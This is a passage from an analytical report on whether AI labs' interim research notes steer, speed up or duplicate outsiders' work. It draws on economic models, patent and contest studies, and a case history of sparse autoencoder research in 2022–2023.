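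The example also assumes that a second solution to A is worthless. If confirming the first result has some value, as the editors of *PLOS Biology* argued, the case for moving the outsider to B is weaker. Both teams solve A a quarter of the time, so if a confirmation were worth 2, a fifth as much as the first solution, the outsider's work would be equally valuable to the field on A or B.

### Why teams hide dead ends

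A lab could also save others time by telling them that an approach doesn't work, but Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, show why a competing firm would keep quiet. In their model, two firms start on a risky line of research that is either worth a lot or a dead end. They can switch to a safe fallback, which is worth less but certain to pay whoever gets there first. Each firm sees the other's successes, but not which line it is on or whether it has hit a dead end. A firm that hits a dead end moves to the fallback and says nothing, because a rival who knew would follow it there.

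The rival then wastes effort in two ways. It may continue with research that the other firm knows is hopeless, or it may give up too early on research that is still promising. The second happens because a long silence is bad news. A success would have become public, so the longer a rival is silent, the more likely it is that the rival has found a dead end and left. A firm that has found nothing itself therefore lowers its estimate that the risky line is good from μ₀ at the start to

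μ(t) = μ₀ / (1 + (1 − μ₀)λt)

after a time t, where λ is the rate at which the rival gets results. Akcigit and Liu illustrate this with numbers based loosely on the drug industry. The risky line has a 17 percent chance of being good, and the faster firm gets a result in about 6.5 percent of months. After 36 months of silence, the slower firm's estimate has fallen to about 6 percent, and it switches to the fallback even if nobody has found a dead end.

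In the same illustration, the two firms together spend an average of 14.9 years of research on the risky line for each successful drug. They would spend 11 years if they shared their dead ends. By keeping them secret, the firms lose about 12 percent of the total value they could have produced.

This assumes that the firms compete for the fallback. If it is worth nothing, a firm has no reason to hide a dead end. But a fallback worth one dollar more than it costs makes both firms secretive, and in the illustration this causes a loss of about $19 million. Akcigit and Liu also work out a scheme in which a firm that proves it has found a dead end receives a payment from its rival. In the one-dollar case, payments of 50 and 20 cents are enough to make both firms report dead ends at once. Akcigit and Liu don't present the scheme as practical, but it shows that a small reward can sometimes overcome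 very damaging secrecy.

The same imbalance appears in the worked example if A turns out to be impossible and only the lab knows. Suppose the lab moves to B, where its expected credit is 3, and the outsider continues with A and gets nothing. If the lab reports the dead end, the outsider moves to B too. With w still at 0.1, the lab's expected credit falls by 0.15 to 2.85, the outsider's rises to 1.65, and the field's expected value rises by 1.5 to 4.5. A little credit for publishing the failure, or a little goodwill, would make up for the lab's loss.

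Reporting dead ends also makes a lab's silence less discouraging to outsiders. If they know the lab always reports its failures, they can take a long silence to mean that the question is still open. This only works if the lab reports regularly and promptly, but Anthropic's note on its handwritten-digit experiments came late.

In the model, a dead end is final, but in interpretability it usually means that one team didn't get what it wanted from one version of a method. A negative report could therefore discourage outsiders from trying an approach that would have worked with some changes. This risk applies to Google DeepMind's later negative results on SAEs. A lab can reduce it by saying exactly what it tried, as Chen and Olah did for models trained to have sparse activity.

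Akcigit and Liu's model also suggests that not all parallel work is waste. If the firms cooperate, they do best when both work on the risky line until one gets an answer, and then both move to the fallback. Taking one line each is never best, because the model assumes that two firms on the same line get results at the sum of their separate rates. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that each extra researcher on a problem helps less, so in their model spreading out can be better. Akcigit and Liu's assumption fits better when two interpretability teams try different ideas and immediately tell each other what failed, while Hopenhayn and Squintani's fits better when two teams train the same SAE on the same model.

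### How rivals affect the time of publication

An outsider who stays in the race must decide how long to improve a result before publishing it. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2015), in *Researcher’s Dilemma*, model two researchers who each have a breakthrough at a random time and keep it secret, so neither knows whether the other has had one yet. A result gains value, up to a point, as its author works on it, but whoever publishes second gets nothing.

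In the simplest case, in which breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ, each researcher works on the idea for a time m that satisfies

L′(m) / L(m) = λ

Here L(m) is the reward for publishing first after working on the idea for a time m, and L′(m) is how fast that reward is growing. The left side is the proportional gain from waiting a little longer, and the right side is the risk of waiting, measured by the rate at which the rival publishes. The best time to publish is when the gain has fallen to the level of the risk.

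For example, suppose a paper's quality is proportional to the years spent on it, but the author discounts later rewards at a rate of 0.5 a year. After m years of work, the proportional gain from waiting is 1/m − 0.5 a year. With no rival, the author publishes when this reaches zero, after two years. With one rival whose breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 0.5 a year, the author publishes after one year. With three such rivals, the risk of being scooped is three times as high, and the author publishes after six months, when the paper is a quarter as good as it would have been without competition.

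Researchers can wait to publish only because their breakthroughs are secret. If both researchers had the breakthrough and both knew it, each would want to publish just before the other, and the waiting time would fall to zero. A lab's note reveals only the lab's own progress, and the lab still doesn't know how far outsiders have got. But an outsider who has the same result and reads that the lab has it too would presumably publish as soon as possible. This supports one part of the second claim, that readers of an update hurry.

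A note that teaches something can also lead researchers to publish earlier or later, depending on what it teaches. If it helps others to have breakthroughs, each of them faces more risk of being scooped and publishes earlier, with less polish. If it increases the proportional gain from further work, for example with a better way to test and improve results, they wait longer. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe for training SAEs probably did some of both, since it helped others to get a first result and described what a good one should look like.

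Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider researchers of unequal ability. The one who has breakthroughs more often always works on them for longer before publishing. The weaker one publishes less mature work, especially when the rival is much stronger. So an outsider who races a lab should publish less mature results than one who races another outsider, even if the two are equally careful. In the model, the weaker researcher can't switch to another problem, but the outsider in the worked example does so when w is low.

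Publication ends the race in this model, so the model can't represent a lab that posts a partial result and keeps working. Song and Zhao (2016) model such a case in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*. Two firms work on a project with two stages, and neither knows whether the first stage is possible. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and collect a reward, but then its rival can start on the second stage too. A firm that succeeds early discloses at once, while one that succeeds later keeps the solution secret in the hope that its rival will soon give up, as firms do after long enough without success. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a lab that has stopped posting about a subject has failed or is keeping a success secret.

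Early disclosure is best in this model because a partial result already earns its full reward. Bobtcheff and colleagues instead assume that a new idea is worth nothing until someone has worked on it. Interim updates seem to fall between these two cases. The teams ask readers not to take the updates too seriously, so an update probably earns less credit than a paper, but it still shows who had an idea first.

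Publishing a partial result can also slow a field down. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists who can join or leave at each stage of a problem. In its example, two microbiologists, with resources of 10 and 6, study how a bacterium jumped from songbirds to poultry. Both work on the first stage, finding the mutations, and whoever succeeds publishes at once. The next stage, explaining how the mutations work, brings the winner a reward of 30. The microbiologist with fewer resources can expect to gain 5.6 from it, after subtracting the value of their time but before the cost of starting. Both continue if starting costs 5, but if it costs 6, the one with fewer resources returns to other work. By the model's formula, the expected time to a solution then rises by 60 percent, from 0.94 to 1.5 units of time. Some scientists would have stayed to the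 end if partial results could not have been published.

Steering people away from a problem can hurt the field even when it prevents duplication. In the worked example it helped because credit matched value. Suppose instead that solving A is worth 20 to the field but still brings only 10 in credit. With w at 0.1, the announcement still moves the outsider to B, but the field's expected value falls from 15 to 13. A lab working on an urgent safety problem might therefore do better to ask for help than just to announce its work.

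Bergstrom and colleagues also find that scientists are more likely to publish a partial result immediately if it is valuable or was easy to get, if they have many or strong competitors, or if they have few resources. In these models, a frontier lab with a large head start has little to gain from posting early. The labs do so anyway, which fits the reasons they gave for their blogs, such as getting feedback and recruiting staff. The models leave out these benefits.

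### How well the models fit AI safety

The assumption that the loser gets nothing is probably the least realistic. Hill and Stein's scooped structural biologists still got most of the citations that winners did, and even the pessimistic guesses in their survey averaged about two-fifths. In the worked example with w at 0.1, an outsider who expects to keep more than about 11 percent of the credit after being beaten will stay on A. If AI safety is like structural biology in this respect, a bare statement of plans should deter few people who care mainly about credit. The prospect of keeping some credit should also make those who stay less hasty. Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that if publications in second-tier journals count towards hiring and tenure, beaten researchers still get some reward, which encourages everyone to take more time.

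Many AI safety researchers also care about how much their work helps to make AI safe, which changes the prediction a good deal. An outsider who cares only about the field's total value leaves A whatever w is, because working on A would add 2.5 and working on B would add 3. With the weak method, A would add 2.9, so this outsider still leaves. With the strong method, it would add 3.5, so the outsider stays. Each of these choices is best for the field. Without the announcement, though, the same outsider would think the lab was equally likely to be on A or not, expect to add 3.75 there, and choose A. Interim updates should therefore be most useful to people who don't care who gets the credit, as long as they know what the lab is doing and judge its chances correctly.

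However, labs recruit partly through these blogs, and an outsider may think that good work on a lab's own problem is the best way to get hired there. With w at 0.1, the better chance of a job only needs to be worth 0.25, a twelfth of the expected credit from B, to keep the outsider on A. This incentive is probably strongest for researchers early in their careers, and it could lead them to copy a lab's agenda even when they expect to finish second.

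The models also leave out collaboration between a lab and an outsider. In the worked example the outsider can only compete or leave, but in AI safety someone who reads an update can write to its authors, offer to test the method on another model, or apply to a fellowship like the one behind Anthropic's most recent notes. An update can therefore draw someone to a lab's problem without starting a race, and a count of the people working on that problem wouldn't show whether they were collaborating or competing.

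Labs also have models that outsiders lack. In terms of the worked example, an outsider's chance of answering a question about an unreleased model is close to zero, whether or not the lab announces its work. If the question can be answered with a downloadable model, the outsider may be as likely as the lab to succeed, and w depends mostly on how early the lab started and how much computing power it has. A statement of plans helps an outsider judge w only if the lab includes how far the work has got.

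## Experiments and natural experiments on early disclosure in other fields

The economic models leave open how strongly people respond when they learn early about a rival's work. Researchers have measured this among contest programmers, inventors and structural biologists, using a randomised experiment, a change in patent law, a public database and a survey. Many of these people had to choose between leaving a problem, copying a rival's approach and hurrying to finish first, as does an outsider who reads a lab's update.

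### A programming contest with open and closed code

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes a contest that is the closest thing to a controlled test of intermediate disclosure, which means making partial results public before a project is finished. Boudreau and Lakhani ran the contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems for prizes. Contestants worked on a problem from Harvard Medical School, which was to write a program that identified the gene segments that made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences as accurately and quickly as possible. The site scored every program automatically, so contestants could submit a version, see its score and try again.

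Of the 733 people who signed up, a little under half were professionals and the rest were students. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by skill, divided the ranking into consecutive sets of three, and randomly assigned one person from each set to each of three groups. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code during the two-week contest. In the open group, every program appeared on the site as soon as its author submitted it, and everyone in the group could read and reuse it. The mixed group followed the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second.

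| | Closed group | Mixed group | Open group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Times someone opened another person's program | 0 | 654 | 1,359 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Final score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

People in the open group did less work. On average, they submitted about three programs each, compared with seven in the closed group, and reported working 10.0 hours, compared with 14.1. About 60 percent of entrants reported their hours. If they were typical, the open group reached a much higher top score with about half as many total hours.

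Some of the difference in effort probably comes from the prizes. Each group had $1,000 a week in prize money. In the closed group, all of it went to the five best programs, with $500 for the winner. In the open group, half went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used, so first prize was $250. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of open code and shared rewards.

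Open code may also have discouraged some people from entering. In the open group, 46 people opened other contestants' programs, about seven each on average, but never submitted one of their own. The open group had only 13 fewer entrants than the closed group, so people who gave up after seeing rival programs could account for the whole gap. Boudreau and Lakhani think some may have done this, but others may just have been curious or wanted to learn.

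The evidence that the entrants converged is stronger, though not for the most obvious reason. Three experts recorded which of ten basic techniques each program used, and Boudreau and Lakhani counted each combination as an approach. The open group tried fewer approaches, but it also submitted far fewer programs. Per program, it actually tried more: one approach for every five programs, against one for every twelve in the closed group. A better measure is how unevenly the programs were spread over the approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani used the Herfindahl index,

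H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ is the share of programs that used approach 1, and so on. If four approaches each have a quarter of the programs, H is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and 1/H gives back the number 4. In the closed group H was 0.099, as if there were ten equally popular approaches. In the open group it was 0.149, as if there were fewer than seven.

Entrants in the open group also converged on approaches that worked. Thirty of the 33 read other people's programs, an average of 34 each, mostly early ones and those with the highest scores. When approaches were ranked by the best score anyone in the experiment achieved with them, every program in the open group used one that was above the median. Scores in the open group tended to rise together, whereas in the closed group each person's score rose and fell independently.

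This helped because they converged on a good approach. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the open group's better results may not carry over to other problems, since people who copy an early leader can all get stuck on an inferior approach. They also ran each set of rules only once, so one very good early program could have made a large difference. The mixed group's results are somewhat reassuring, because they fall between those of the other two groups in every row of the table except the median score, where the mixed group did best.

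TopCoder insisted that both main groups see everyone's scores and ranks throughout, so the experiment can show what open code adds to a public ranking but not what the ranking did by itself. The economists Lemus and Marshall have studied prediction contests with public leaderboards, where seeing a rival's score can encourage an entrant who is close enough to catch up, or discourage one so far behind that more work probably won't win. Outsiders are in much the same position when a lab announces a good result without the method, so their response should also depend on the size of the lab's head start.

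### Patent applications made public after 18 months

Before November 29, 2000, the US patent office normally kept an application secret until it granted the patent. For applications filed on or after that date, the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 has the office publish them 18 months after filing. Inventors can opt out if they don't seek a patent abroad. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) estimate in *Patent Publication and Innovation* that the change made applications public about a year and a half earlier on average.

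Patent offices also record one kind of duplication. When an examiner finds that an earlier patent already covers an applicant's idea, or makes it obvious, they reject the claim and cite the earlier patent. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, call this a blocking and count the blockings each patent causes.

Suppose one firm applies to patent a battery coating in December 2000, and a second firm, unaware of the first, applies to patent the same coating in 2003. The examiner cites the first firm's patent in rejecting the second application, so the first patent has blocked one application. Under the new law, the first application became public in June 2002. If the second firm had read it and worked on something else, the first patent would not have blocked its application. So if early publication reduces duplication, patents filed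 just after the law took effect should block fewer later applications than patents filed just before.

Lück and colleagues tested this with three comparisons. The main one used 17,382 patents filed within a month of the date by inventors who sought protection only in the United States. The second followed inventions with both a US and a European application, and measured how blockings by the US application changed relative to blockings by its European counterpart. The third compared US-only patents with US patents whose inventors had also applied abroad, where patent offices already published applications after 18 months.

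| Comparison | Fall in blockings by US examiners | Fall in blockings by European examiners |
|---|---|---|
| US-only patents filed just before and just after the date | 10–13% | 5–10% |
| US and European applications for the same invention | No data | 7% |
| US-only patents and patents also sought abroad | 4–5% | 3–4% |

The last row probably understates the effect. Blockings also fell for patents that inventors had sought abroad, and Lück and colleagues think this is because people pay more attention to what the US office publishes. As a check, they compared patents from the roughly 15 percent of US-only applicants who chose to keep their applications secret with similar patents from before the law. They found no significant change in blockings, as one would expect if publication caused the fall.

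The European figures are the better guide because the US data on rejections begin only in March 2008, when most patents filed in late 2000 would have been public for years under either rule. Lück and colleagues used the European records, which go back to 1977, partly because of this gap. A reasonable reading is that publishing a year and a half earlier prevented between one in twenty and one in ten of these collisions.

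It is less clear how much research this saved. An inventor who reads a rival's application can do the same research as before and have a lawyer write the claims differently. Lück and colleagues' most cautious estimate therefore counts only the time that inventors, lawyers and examiners no longer spend on claims that would be rejected. At ten hours for each of about 490,000 rejections avoided in the US over nine years, that comes to roughly 5 million hours. Research spending did not fall after the law, so firms that avoided duplicating a rival's work probably did other research instead.

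The measure also misses some duplication. An inventor who gives up halfway through a project after a rival's application appears never files an application that could be blocked. In the data this looks like a success for early disclosure, even though the inventor had already done half the work.

Hegde and colleagues studied the same law and asked how similar patents were to one another. According to Lück and colleagues, an earlier version of the study compared patents by which of 7,154 technical classes patent offices had assigned them to. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patents in exactly the same classes and 0 for two with none in common. If each patent is in two classes and they share one, the similarity is 0.5.

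After the law, very similar patents overlapped less, and distant but related ones overlapped more. Close competitors seem to have used the published applications to move away from each other's work, while more distant inventors used them as a source of ideas.

Other results from Hegde and colleagues suggest that early publication helped inventors in general. Later inventors cited US patents more often and sooner, and fewer applicants abandoned their applications. In the working-paper version (2022), Hegde and colleagues also report that research spending rose by 4 percent at firms for which patents had taken one standard deviation longer to be granted, and which therefore had the most to gain from earlier publication.

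Some firms did not want to disclose early. Nintendo filed 33 US patent applications in the month before and the month after the law took effect, 29 of them on the last day of the old rules. Lück and colleagues found that 4.5 percent of the firms that applied in those two months filed most heavily on that day. Their results did not change when they left that day out.

### Races in structural biology

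Structural biologists disclose very little before they publish. In Hill and Stein's survey for *Scooped!*, 80 percent said they rarely or never circulate a preprint before journal publication. The field can therefore show how scientists behave when they suspect they have rivals and can't see how far those rivals have got, but it can't show the effects of early disclosure.

Competing research teams can learn about each other very late. A team at Leiden University collected its data on a protein complex in February 2012. A team at the University of California, Irvine, collected data on the same complex that September, but uploaded its structure in March 2013, a week before the Leiden team did. The Leiden team learned about the Irvine paper, which appeared in *Science*, while its own paper was under review. It published an essentially identical account of how the two proteins fit together in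 a less prominent journal. If the Leiden team had posted an interim update in the spring of 2012, the Irvine team could have read it months before collecting its own data. The Irvine team might then have chosen another protein, or it might have hurried even more.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used 20,434 newly solved structures from the Protein Data Bank to measure the rush to promising proteins that Stein's thesis had described. They estimated how promising each protein had looked by predicting its citations from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

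Races were about 60 percent more common for the promising proteins, occurring for roughly 10 percent of them and 6 percent of the others. Projects typically took 1.8 years, and scientists finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner, but the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Quality here means how detailed the data were and how well the finished model fitted them, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper. The difference remained when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, which rules out the explanation that careless scientists prefer popular proteins.

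Promising proteins might also be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein compared other scientists with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to solve many structures for everyone's use. These groups had less reason to care about priority, since they published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. If difficulty were the only explanation, the quality of work on promising proteins should have fallen as much for these groups as for other scientists, but it fell less. After subtracting the groups' smaller decline, Hill and Stein attribute 0.4 standard deviations of lost quality and about four months of lost working time to competition.

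The structural genomics groups also uploaded their results sooner, an average of 0.6 years after collecting the data, compared with 1.7 years for other scientists. Their job was easier because their proteins were simpler and they rarely had a paper to write. Even so, their record suggests that sharing results early doesn't by itself lead to careless work.

Hill and Stein estimate that later teams eventually closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality by producing better versions of the same structures. But a better version usually required a whole new experiment, and they estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

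The closest parallel to a lab's announcement is a survey experiment in the same paper. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had preliminary results on a project. They told some that the chance of another team working on something very similar was below 10 percent, and others that it was above 90 percent. Among the 309 respondents, those without a likely rival planned to spend 17 months finishing the project, while those with one planned to spend 11 months. Those with a likely rival also scored 3.4 percent lower on an index of six planned precautions, including repeating the key experiments and reviewing the code. When 8,237 scientists across ten fields, from ecology to optics, answered the same questions, those with a likely rival planned to finish sooner in every field.

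A real announcement would probably change plans by less than six months, because scientists already expect competition. When Hill and Stein asked about a project without mentioning rivals, structural biologists put the chance of a competing team at 57 percent if the project was good enough for a middling journal and 72 percent if it was good enough for a top one. If their plans change in proportion to that estimate, confirming that a rival exists would save only about one and a half to two and a half months.

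The survey also can't show whether an announcement steers people away from a project, because respondents had to say how long they would take to complete it and couldn't answer that they would drop it. Respondents described plans rather than actions, and fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied.

Reputation partly determines how much an outsider should fear losing to a frontier lab. *Scooped!*, by Hill and Stein, found that well-known teams received 65 percent of the two papers' combined citations when they beat obscure teams, while obscure teams that beat well-known ones received only 46 percent. An obscure team racing a well-known one could therefore expect its share of the citations to be only 11 percentage points higher if it won (46 percent) than if it lost (35 percent).

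The effect on a career can be larger. Scientists who lost a race received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work than those who won. The gap was 34 percent for novices and 16 percent for veterans. A doctoral student may therefore be right to avoid a problem that an established researcher can safely keep working on.

### The results side by side

The studies measured different things, and several of the gaps in the table below come from their design.

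| Study | What people knew about rivals | Steering away | Convergence | Haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and Lakhani, contest | Scores and complete code, immediately | 28% fewer entrants, perhaps partly because of smaller top prizes | Programs concentrated on fewer approaches | Not tested, because the deadlines were fixed |
| Lück and colleagues, patents | Full applications, after 18 months | 3–13% fewer blockings | Not measured | Not measured |
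| Hegde and colleagues, patents | Full applications, after 18 months | Less overlap between very similar patents | More overlap between distant but related patents | Not measured |
| Hill and Stein, protein data | Only that a protein looked promising | Not measured | More races for promising proteins | Work finished 2–4 months sooner, at lower quality |
| Hill and Stein, survey | Only that a rival was likely | Not a possible answer | Not measured | Planned time cut from 17 months to 11 |

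The evidence that disclosure steers people away from rivals' work comes mostly from patents, where people could read exactly what a rival had done and the law stopped them from claiming it again. The best evidence that disclosure leads people to converge on one approach comes from the contest, where they could copy a rival's code and still win a prize. The evidence of rushed work comes from settings where scientists thought they had rivals but couldn't see those rivals' work, and where being first brought extra credit.

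Contestants had already chosen their problem and converged on a method for solving it, while structural biologists used the same standard methods and converged on the same proteins. An interim update could cause either kind of convergence, since a training recipe mainly affects which method outsiders use and a statement of priorities mainly affects which problem they choose. The claim about priorities assumes that one respected team's announcement can make a problem popular, which none of these studies tested.

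### What carries over to lab notes

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using the invention, so someone who duplicates it may get nothing for the effort. An interim update gives a lab no such right, so an outsider can repeat the work, improve on it and publish the result, and may receive much of the credit. If early publication prevented only 5 to 10 percent of collisions between inventors who faced this legal barrier, a lab's update might prevent a smaller share.

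However, an informal custom can sometimes serve the same purpose as a legal right. In the early days of protein crystallography, according to Hill and Stein, the few scientists in the field had an honour system that discouraged them from encroaching on projects they knew to be in progress. This required only that they know what the others were working on, and a lab's statement of plans provides that information. The custom broke down as the field became larger and more competitive. Mechanistic interpretability was still small in April 2024, when Anthropic estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time jobs, so a similar custom may have been possible then. It will be harder to maintain if the field grows, and some outsiders may not want to leave a safety problem to the company whose models are in question.

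Where a lab posts a note probably matters too. Blockings fell even for inventions that a foreign office would have published after 18 months anyway, apparently because more people read the US publications. A note on the Alignment Forum may likewise prevent more duplication than the same note on a company's own site.

The patent office publishes all non-exempt applications after 18 months. Some large research projects have had stricter rules. Laboratories in the Human Genome Project, an example Boudreau and Lakhani use, agreed to release each stretch of DNA sequence within 24 hours of finding it, in return for guaranteed funding. Under a rule like this, other researchers can assume that a group that has posted nothing has nothing to post. Frontier labs follow no schedule, so outsiders can infer much less from their silence.

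The best delay is also unclear. For interpretability, 18 months would often be too long. Anthropic published its main paper on SAE features in large models only four months after an early note on the subject. But in the contest, the mixed group, which kept its code private for half the time, had nearly as many entrants and tried nearly as many approaches as the closed group, and still achieved a better top score. If that result is typical, a lab might do well to let outside teams work independently for a while before it posts its method, especially when nobody knows which approach is best. The drawback is that outsiders could waste that time on an approach the lab already knows is hopeless.

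Labs also choose how much detail to put in a note, whereas a patent application has to describe the invention and the contest website published complete programs with their scores. Some interim updates are nearly as detailed, such as Anthropic's April 2024 recipe for training SAEs, and readers may adopt the method, as the open group did. A note that only names a subject gives readers about as much information as the scientists in Hill and Stein's survey had. It may make researchers who are already committed to the subject hurry, without giving them anything to build on.

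Convergence is probably riskier in interpretability than it was in the contest. Contestants could check within minutes whether a copied approach had raised their score, and everyone could see in the ranking when someone had found a better one. Interpretability researchers have no agreed score for how well they understand a model, so outsiders who adopt a lab's method may take much longer to find out if it is worse than the alternatives.

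Voluntary disclosure may also leave out the most contested work. Patents from US-only applicants who opted for secrecy went on to block more applications than earlier patents had. Lück and colleagues think this is probably because applicants kept their most important inventions secret. If labs choose the same way, they will post least about the problems where outsiders are most likely to duplicate their work.

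## A case history of sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2023

The development of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is the best-documented case in AI safety of several teams posting early results while working on the same problem. A start-up published the method in December 2022 as an unfinished experiment. Over the next ten months, Anthropic and a group of outsiders each developed it further and published similar papers 19 days apart.

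### An unfinished result from Conjecture

When Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described superposition in 2022, they suggested that researchers could either train models without it or use dictionary learning to extract the features afterwards. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London, tried dictionary learning that December and described their experiments in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They wrote that they were sharing the results quickly so that others could build on them in parallel.

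Their clearest result came from artificial data. They invented 512 features, packed them into 256 dimensions, and trained an SAE that saw only the packed data. To measure how well it had found the original features, they used a score called mean max cosine similarity,

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

where g₁ to gₙ are the true directions, the d's are the directions the SAE has learned, and cos is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has learned (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The best match for the first true direction scores 0.8 and the best match for the second scores 1, so the MMCS is 0.9. On the artificial data, SAEs recovered the true features almost completely, even with several times more features than they needed. This surprised the three researchers, because an SAE can rebuild its input accurately without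 finding the features that produced it.

Their results on a small language model were much less clear. With artificial data, dead features had appeared when the SAE was too large, so the researchers hoped that finding them would show an SAE had room for every feature. In the language model, they found no dead features even in their largest SAEs. They took this as "very weak, tentative evidence" that the model, which had 256 dimensions, held more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension. In April 2023 they posted a short update on a model with 16 dimensions, for which they estimated 512 to 1,024 features, or 32 to 64 per dimension. By then they suspected they had trained the earlier SAEs far too little.

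Conjecture had expected to continue the project but moved to a different research agenda, and Sharkey and many of its other interpretability researchers left. The project's code stayed private. If the team had waited to publish until it had a finished paper, it might never have published the work, although Sharkey would presumably have taken the idea to a new job.

### Anthropic's note and the replications

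On May 24, 2023, in its first Circuits Updates, Anthropic wrote that people often asked where its work on superposition was going, and that the team was now focusing on dictionary learning. It credited Sharkey and colleagues with investigating the same approach and thanked them for their comments. Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's note, had also commented on their Conjecture report before its publication.

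Readers could learn from the note what Anthropic was working on but not which method it would choose. The team thought SAEs were less likely than standard dictionary learning to find features that the model couldn't use, but it had found them more fragile and more sensitive to their settings. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would use something else, or even that SAEs weren't worth pursuing.

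Anthropic also proposed finding the right number of features by choosing the number that let the model's activity be described with the least information. This worked on artificial data, but by October Bricken and colleagues had found that on a real model the measure generally didn't track how readable the features were. An outsider who built on the idea that summer would have been working on a method that Anthropic later gave up.

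On June 2, nine days after Anthropic's note, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs posted a replication of Conjecture's results on artificial data. They released their code because Conjecture's was private, listed their next steps and invited others to join them. They also noted that Bricken, at Anthropic, had already repeated the experiment. Two weeks later they reported replicating the core results on a small language model. They asked for a few thousand dollars to have a language model judge how readable the features were, at about 20 cents a query. OpenAI later gave them credits for its models, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing power through EleutherAI.

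The replicators also found a mistake in the original design. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had divided the sparsity penalty by the number of features in the SAE, so doubling the number of features halved the penalty. As a result, they thought that larger SAEs needed a higher α and that researchers had to tune α and size together. Cunningham and Riggs wrote their own code but copied the division, and they saw the same pattern until they realised the cause. After they removed the division, one value of α worked for a wide range of sizes. A reader had suspected the cause in the comments on the original report, where Sharkey defended the division as practical, though he later called it "pretty silly".

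In this case, a second team inherited an error from an interim update, but an open replication also corrected it quickly. The error had gone uncorrected for six months while few people were using the method, and the replicators explained it within two weeks of their first post.

By mid-July the outsiders had also posted readable features from a six-layer model and evidence that these features were easier to understand than neurons. Anthropic could therefore have read the main result about two months before the outsiders published their paper.

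### The two papers

Cunningham and colleagues submitted their paper on September 15, 2023. Its five authors included Riggs, Robert Huben, and Sharkey, who supervised the project and was by then at Apollo Research. Anthropic's paper, with 24 authors, followed on October 4.

The teams trained their SAEs on different parts of a language model. The outsiders mainly studied the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Anthropic studied an MLP layer, a layer of neurons that processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately.

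| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 6 and 24 layers | One-layer model trained for the study |
| Part of the model | Mainly the residual stream | MLP layer |
| Samples of activity per SAE | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Dead features | No special treatment | Reset during training |
| Tests of readability | Automated, using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Human scoring, and automated tests using Claude |
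| Tests of effect on the model | Swapping features between two sentences, and switching features off | Switching features off, or holding them at a high value |

Huben later said that the outsiders usually trained on 10 million tokens, which would make Anthropic's dataset 800 times as large. Cunningham and colleagues could complete a training run in under an hour on one graphics processor. But the outsiders studied bigger language models, while Anthropic used its extra resources to study a very small one thoroughly. Huben estimated that, excluding the parts that only convert tokens to and from numbers, Anthropic's model had about 200,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 19 million and 300 million for the Pythia models.

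Both teams used an automated test that OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation of the feature. A model then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activity in other passages, and the feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Cunningham and colleagues found that their features scored higher than neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Many features still scored low. The first five features in one early layer, which were not hand-picked, averaged 0.31, and one of them, explained as relating to actions, scored −0.11.

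Anthropic added a human test in which Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which meant that Jermyn couldn't guess what the typical neuron represented. In another test, Claude used an explanation of each feature or neuron to guess which tokens it made more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent by chance. These tests strengthen Anthropic's evidence for readability, although relying on a single rater who is also an author is a weakness.

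Cunningham and colleagues went further by running a task-specific test that has no equivalent in Anthropic's paper. In sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model has to predict "Bob". They replaced Bob with Vanessa in a second sentence, copied features from that sentence into the first, and measured how close the model's prediction for the first came to its prediction for the second. To get equally close, they needed to copy fewer SAE features than components from a standard statistical method.

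### How much was duplicated

The two teams duplicated the central finding that an SAE trained on a real language model produces features that are easier to understand than the model's neurons. They probably also duplicated a good deal of engineering, because each had to find settings that worked.

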